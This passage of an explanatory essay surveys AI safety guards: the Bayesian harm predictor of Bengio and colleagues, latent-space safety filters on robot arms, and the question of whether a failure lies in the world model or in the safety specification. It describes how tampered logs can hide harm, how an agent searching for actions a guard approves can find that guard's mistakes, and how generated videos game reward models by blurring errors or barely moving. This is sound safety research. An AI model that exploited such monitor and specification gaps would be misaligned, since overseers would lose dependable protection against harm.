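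The design builds the difference between harm that occurred and harm that was recorded into the training data. Most text enters as a claim with a source and a date. For example, the data would state only that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That the Earth is in fact doing so is a separate statement, whose truth is unobserved. During training, the predictor has to consider that statement as a possible explanation for the claim.

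For the delivery robot, "the log reports no injuries" and "nobody breathed the fumes" would be separate statements from the beginning. After tampering, a predictor could give a high probability both to a clean log and to people having been exposed. The simpler theory in the 2024 paper, in which the log always matches the facts, lost weight in that situation.

Direct measurements are an exception because they enter as facts, so their wording matters. If someone covers the sensor, "the sensor read zero" is still true, but "there was no gas in the room" may not be. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting data this way but don't provide an algorithm, and they expect occasional errors.

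"Nobody breathed the fumes" might also mean something different to the predictor than it does to people, such as that nobody would ever find out if someone had. Bengio and colleagues argue that a distorted meaning would less compactly explain how the same words are used across paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and claims from many sources. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

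The argument is more convincing for text than for camera footage. People have written a lot about poisonings that nobody noticed at first and about thieves who fooled cameras, so the training data would contain evidence that events and records can differ. The argument is weaker for kinds of deception that nobody has uncovered. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed, because the network may hold information that it can't express in statements.

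The proposed guard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by too much. The prediction averages over possible readings of harm, whereas the 2024 rule used the most pessimistic theory it kept. In the robot's table, averaging gives the storeroom a risk of 0.6% and the container 0.4%, so only a threshold between those two figures would block the storeroom and allow the container. The 2024 rule with α = 1% gives them risks of 30% and 0.8%. Averaging should make the guard less prone to paralysis, but it weakens the protection when the correct reading of harm has little weight.

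The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger: that training accidentally produces a predictor that keeps rating dangerous actions as low-risk. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that training doesn't steer the predictor towards them because it never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

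They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a misreading of harm would be one error repeated across many turns, not 10,000 separate mistakes. If a predictor takes "harm" to mean harm that users report, it will misjudge every turn on which a user is harmed and doesn't report it. Bengio and colleagues expect such a misreading to be rare, because it would conflict with much else that the predictor has learned. But the theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior for the training data, not by the true world. If the data lead the ideal posterior to the same misreading, a predictor that matches it perfectly can count as safe.

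They also leave open which event the designers should name as harmful. They write that a definition of harm that withstood optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they don't think the guard needs a perfect definition.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using the predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems. It states that the safety case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. These exclusions are more serious in combination, because an agent that searches for actions the guard will approve can find the guard's honest mistakes, just as a policy trained in a simulator finds the simulator's errors. The 2024 paper had already listed this as an open problem.

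## Robots that learn both the world and the danger from images

Some robots already run a safety filter, a simpler kind of guard than the Bayesian one. A person or another program controls the robot, and the filter overrides any action it predicts will lead to a failure. Recent versions learn from camera images both how the world works and what a failure looks like. Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon University has tested several on real robot arms.

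In most of the failures the group reports, it is fairly clear which learned part was wrong. But both parts rely on the same compressed images, so an error in one can hide or even cause an error in the other.

### Keeping the sweets in the bag

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write down, such as spilling an open bag of Skittles. It has three learned parts:

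- An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state.
- A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
- A failure classifier gives each latent state a score ℓ, which is negative if the state shows a failure.

The encoder and the transition model make up the world model, and the classifier serves as the safety specification. From these parts, the researchers trained a safety value V for each latent state z:

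V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted state after action a, and V is the worst score the robot will meet from z onwards if it always takes the safest action. If V is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does, and no later recovery can cancel it. The filter checks V at the state that a proposed action would lead to. If V is too low there, the robot takes the safest action instead. V comes entirely from predictions, so the robot learned to avoid spills without spilling any more sweets.

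In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts, the filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

For the Skittles, the researchers labelled 1,300 recordings by hand, including 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled. To test the filter, they trained a dangerous policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those it lost only one sweet.

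The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to stop spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the failure came from an error in the world model.

A world model can also make the filter too cautious. The researchers trained one for a simulated car using footage that contained no right turns. The filter then treated a collision as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

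### Predictions that jump to safety

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found a more dangerous error. Their simulated car had to avoid an area that it never entered in the training footage. When the world model predicted a drive into this area, the car appeared somewhere safe in the next predicted frame. The classifier was right that the new position was safe, so the error was in the world model.

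Their remedy is to treat predictions as failures if the world model probably can't be trusted. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree, u. They then choose a threshold ε that familiar footage rarely exceeds. The new failure score is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The score is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the disagreement is above the threshold.

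The disagreement has to concern the step from one state to the next, because the car's new position looks normal after the jump. In a test with a hazard that was missing from the training data, this method classified states with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) of 94%. A method that only checked whether the predicted state looked unusual scored 77%. With the threshold raised by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

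The researchers also had a simulated arm pull the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 different starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter that also avoids uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but it intervened about five times as often as the original. When a real robot arm played Jenga, fewer towers fell with the new filter. Seo and colleagues warn that a world model can still be wrong about familiar situations, where the networks may agree.

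*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adapts to the errors it observes. The filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the latest camera image, works out a set of plausible errors, and uses the lowest safety value across that set. This is worst-case planning against errors in the world model, so it isn't designed to catch hazards that the classifier misses.

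### Heat that the camera cannot show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a hazard that an ordinary camera barely shows. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the average temperature of the wax had to stay at or below 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels for the classifier. The robot's controller kept the pan on the plate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax exceeded the limit.

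The researchers trained three versions and ran each one 20 times. They also estimated how much knowing the encoder's output would reduce uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot.

| World model | Pan lifted | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sees and predicts colour images | 3 of 20 | 22% |
| Sees colour images, predicts colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 15% |
| Sees and predicts both | 20 of 20 | 85% |

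The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax was too hot, but the action it chose as safe was usually to leave the pan where it was. In one recorded lift, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating. In about 90% of the cases where this model's predictions differed from those of the model with both cameras, it predicted overheating that didn't happen. If the predicted outcome of lifting is no safer than that of staying, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift.

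The 72°C limit was correct, so the fault was in what the system had learned about heat. This was mainly an error in the world model, but the classifier used the same latent states and couldn't reliably recognise hot wax either.

The middle version still couldn't observe the temperature, and it intervened earlier and less consistently than the version with both cameras. But by predicting infrared images during training, it had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps. Kim and colleagues couldn't determine whether the improvement came from better latent states or from better predictions of what actions do.

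In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill, but not whether the bottle is full. The colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials. The classifier could recognise spilled rice, so the error was in the prediction.

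Caution can compensate for this kind of error. The researchers used 50 recorded spills to set a risk threshold for each model, aiming to let through no more than about 12% of spills. The threshold was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch. With a full bottle, spills then occurred in 14% of trials for both models. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only filter allowed 18% of pours and the filter with touch allowed 60%.

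The last of these tests is harder to classify. A simulated vehicle starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. The colour images show damage from overheating only after the vehicle has left the plate. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it overheats without visible damage.

If the specification is the written limit on heat, the error is in the world model, which fails to predict that the vehicle will exceed the limit. If the specification is the learned classifier, which in effect detects burnt-looking vehicles, the plan satisfies it in reality as well as in the world model's predictions, so the specification has a gap. This is the earlier distinction between harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded. Either way, the engineers need training data about heat.

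### Blame that depends on the order of repair

Even when both parts are clearly defined, their shares of an error may not be. Suppose a world model gives a plan a 10% chance of taking the robot into a certain room, but the true chance is 50%. Entering the room always causes harm, and the classifier misses it. The filter's estimate of the harm then depends on which parts are correct:

| | Classifier misses the harm | Classifier counts the harm |
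|---|---|---|
| World model predicts 10% entry | 0% | 10% |
| World model predicts 50% entry | 0% | 50% |

The filter's estimate starts at 0%, and the true value is 50%. If the engineers correct the world model first, the estimate stays at 0%, so this order attributes all 50 points of the error to the specification and none to the world model. If they correct the specification first, the estimate rises to 10%, and correcting the world model then raises it to 50%. This order attributes 10 points to the specification and 40 to the world model.

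The formula used for the delivery robot corrects the world model first, but the arithmetic works equally well in the other order. Forty of the 50 points appear only when both the world model and the specification are right, so whichever is corrected second gets credit for them. Averaging the two orders, which is also a convention, attributes 20 points to the world model and 30 to the specification.

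The table is more useful than any split. With a limit of 1%, correcting the classifier alone would have been enough to reject the plan, but correcting the world model alone would not. With a limit of 20%, neither correction alone would have been enough. The substitution test replaces only the world model, and the plan still passes at 0%. The test correctly detects the specification gap but doesn't reveal the large error in the world model.

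### Specifications that agree until the odds change

Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. One specification gives them harm scores of 1 and 0, and another gives both a score of 0.5. The average harm is 0.5 under both specifications, so a planner that uses the average would treat the action the same way. If a corrected world model gives the first outcome a 90% probability, the average rises to 0.9 under the first specification but stays at 0.5 under the second.

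*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for reward functions. Some data, such as an expert's choices, depend only on the average reward of each action. Even unlimited data of this kind can't rule out other reward functions with the same averages. For any second world, and any choice of averages for the actions whose outcomes have different odds there, one of these reward functions produces those averages.

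With two outcomes, finding such a reward takes only two equations. To average 0.5 at even odds and 0 at 90 to 10, the scores must be −0.125 and 1.125:

0.5 × (−0.125) + 0.5 × 1.125 = 0.5

0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0

Harm scores usually must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the problem. In this example, a specification that fits the old data could still predict harm anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 under the new odds.

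An improvement to the world model can therefore expose an error in the specification that no test using the old model's odds could have found. To the engineers, the new world model would seem to have broken a working filter.

This is less of a problem for filters that learn from labelled images, because a person labels each outcome rather than an average. Labels for the two outcomes would show which specification was right. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can occur. The ambiguity also disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happens next. Data from environments with different odds can reduce it.

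But even those ideal comparisons don't determine the reward for steps that are impossible in the training environment, and a faulty world model can predict such steps.

### Scoring pictures that could never occur

Talvitie's *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* illustrates this with a simple computer game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10 and a bullseye adds 20. The reward function detects a hit by the explosion on the screen.

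The world model predicts each pixel from a small surrounding area, which is sometimes too small to include both the target and the bullet below it. When the bullet hits, the model draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game. The reward function is correct for every screen the real game can produce, but it awards nothing for this explosion, so shooting seems to waste points.

It isn't obvious whether the model or the reward function is at fault. The predicted screen is wrong, but a reward function that gave it 20 points would lead to good plans, and that value can't be learned from recordings of the real game. Talvitie therefore runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward function to give each predicted screen the points earned in the real game.

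In tests with the limited model, planners that used the "perfect" reward function failed. When both the world model and the reward function learned from these parallel runs, the planner did about as well as one with a perfect world model. Talvitie also proves a bound on planning error that measures only the difference between the rewards in the model and those in reality, with no separate term for errors in the predicted screens. The proof assumes that the game involves no chance and that the simulated actions don't depend on what is on the screen.

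This kind of repair ties the specification to one faulty world model. If the engineers improve the model, they may have to retrain the reward function. The repair also can't always work for a classifier. When the simulated car jumped to safety, the false prediction looked like an ordinary safe position. A classifier trained to label that image a failure would also reject the same position when the car had really reached it.

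### World models that learn only what the specification scores

A specification can also determine what the world model learns. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that engineers might want this because earlier research found that more accurate world models often don't lead to higher rewards. In the largest group of the 46 papers they survey, researchers look for models that give the same values as the true environment, even if their other predictions differ.

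Such a model can save computing power by leaving out irrelevant detail, such as the pattern on a carpet. But if the safety specification omits a harm, the model can leave out that harm too.

Suppose the delivery robot's world model learns only to predict the gas alarm. Neither the storeroom nor an open courtyard has a sensor, so the alarm never goes off on either route, and the model represents both with the same latent state. As before, 30% of storeroom deliveries expose someone to the fumes, while courtyard deliveries expose nobody.

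The engineers then realise their mistake and train a new classifier to predict exposure from the latent state. Both routes have the same latent state, so the classifier can only learn their average exposure. If one in 100 of these deliveries used the storeroom, that average is 0.3%, and both routes pass the 1% limit.

Planning for the worst case over many such models wouldn't help if they all merged the two routes. One of them might preserve the difference by accident, but nothing in the training ensures this. Adding a better rule worked when the world model predicted exposure, but here the rule couldn't distinguish routes that the model had already merged. The engineers would have to retrain the world model with data that distinguish the routes.

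The infrared experiment suggests that this could be prevented by training the world model to predict more than the current specification requires, which makes the model more likely to contain information that a later specification requires. In that experiment, the model trained to predict infrared images learned something useful about heat, although it never received those images as input.

### A world model trained against a flawed reward

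Engineers can also train the world model itself to score well on a learned reward. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, did this with models that generate videos of robots carrying out tasks. They started with two standard reward models for generated video, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The scores changed little and the videos barely improved. Some of the worst videos nevertheless scored quite well, and the researchers identified four patterns:

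- Blur, shadows or obstructing objects hid physical errors.
- The robot hardly moved, so little could go wrong.
- The background became simpler.
- The video seemed to match the instructions but broke the laws of physics.

A video with hidden errors scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, and one with impossible physics scored 3 out of 5 for physics.

If a robot planned with such a model, the model might predict a successful grasp where a real one would fail. By the substitution test, the fault would be in the world model, because the plan would fail in reality. But the model would have learned this error through training against the reward. Retraining on real footage might remove the error, but further training against the same reward could bring it back.

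Li and colleagues replaced the reward models with an AI agent that separates what happened from what should have happened. It first describes the video without seeing the instructions, then lists what the instructions require, and finally compares the two. It can also re-examine individual frames and track moving points. The reward combines scores between 0 and 1 for the task (T), physics (P) and visual quality (V):

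(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

This formula alone would still give a reward of 0.3 to a beautiful and physically plausible video of a failed task. The researchers therefore added a rule that sets the reward to zero if the task clearly failed or the video doesn't show whether it succeeded.

They tested the rewards on 60 clips that deserved no credit. Both standard reward models gave all 60 a positive score. The agent gave a positive score to none with one underlying language model and to three with another. Without the zero rule, it rewarded 48 and 51, so this rule accounts for most of the improvement. When the agent could see the instructions while describing the video, it rewarded six clips with each language model.

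These results probably overstate the agent's performance. The researchers had used the same clips to develop it, and an automatic system supplied the correct answers. The test also counts any score above zero as an error, which penalizes reward models that aren't designed to give zeros. Training with the new reward improved three world models by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points on questions about robot videos, but these runs also used a new method for exploring different movements.

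### How engineers can still find the fault

None of this makes the two failures impossible to tell apart in practice. Engineers can locate many faults by making three comparisons:

- the filter's prediction with the classifier's verdict on the real images that follow
- the classifier's verdict with an instrument that measures the hazard directly
- the written rule with what people actually mind

In the rice example, the first comparison reveals a failure to predict the spill beforehand. Spills could be recognised from real images, though: a simple test classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on encoded real images did so with a balanced accuracy of 98.8%.

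The second comparison shows a fault in the wax case. A similar classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 62.6% with real colour images, where guessing would give 50%, and 98.3% with infrared images. Better predictions of the colour images therefore couldn't have solved the problem. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because it was 87% even with the colour images.

The third comparison needs people's judgment. The rice experiment counted a spill as a failure only if more than five grains fell out. Someone who minds four grains on the table would object to this rule, but the first two comparisons would not reveal the problem, because a perfect classifier and a perfect world model would pass both.

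Changing one part at a time also helps. For the robot that might enter the harmful room, the engineers could calculate all four entries in the table instead of arguing about how much each part contributed. This takes a lot of computation with the original latent filter, because its designers must recompute the safety value whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (2025) lets people change that definition while the robot is running. They specify a failure by its similarity to other latent states, with a threshold for how similar a state must be to count. Engineers can then test several specifications with the same world model, as long as the latent states represent the hazard.

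Training the parts separately also makes faults easier to trace. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes several ways to combine a world model with a safety classifier. Engineers can train the classifier on the latent states of a finished world model, include the safety labels in the world model's own training, or train a separate encoder on the labels and leave the world model unchanged. With a separate encoder, they can correct the classifier without changing the world model's predictions. However, an encoder trained only on the labels tends to miss any hazard the labels omit.

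Some errors come from combining the world model with the classifier, so engineers also have to test the two together. They can check the classifier on images that the world model generates, which would reveal problems like the malformed explosion, and they can vary the odds of different outcomes. The repair rounds of Amigo and colleagues already test a world model and a reward model together. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. One team may develop the system that forecasts traffic and another the system that controls the car, and the car can fail when the two systems work together even if each passes its own tests.
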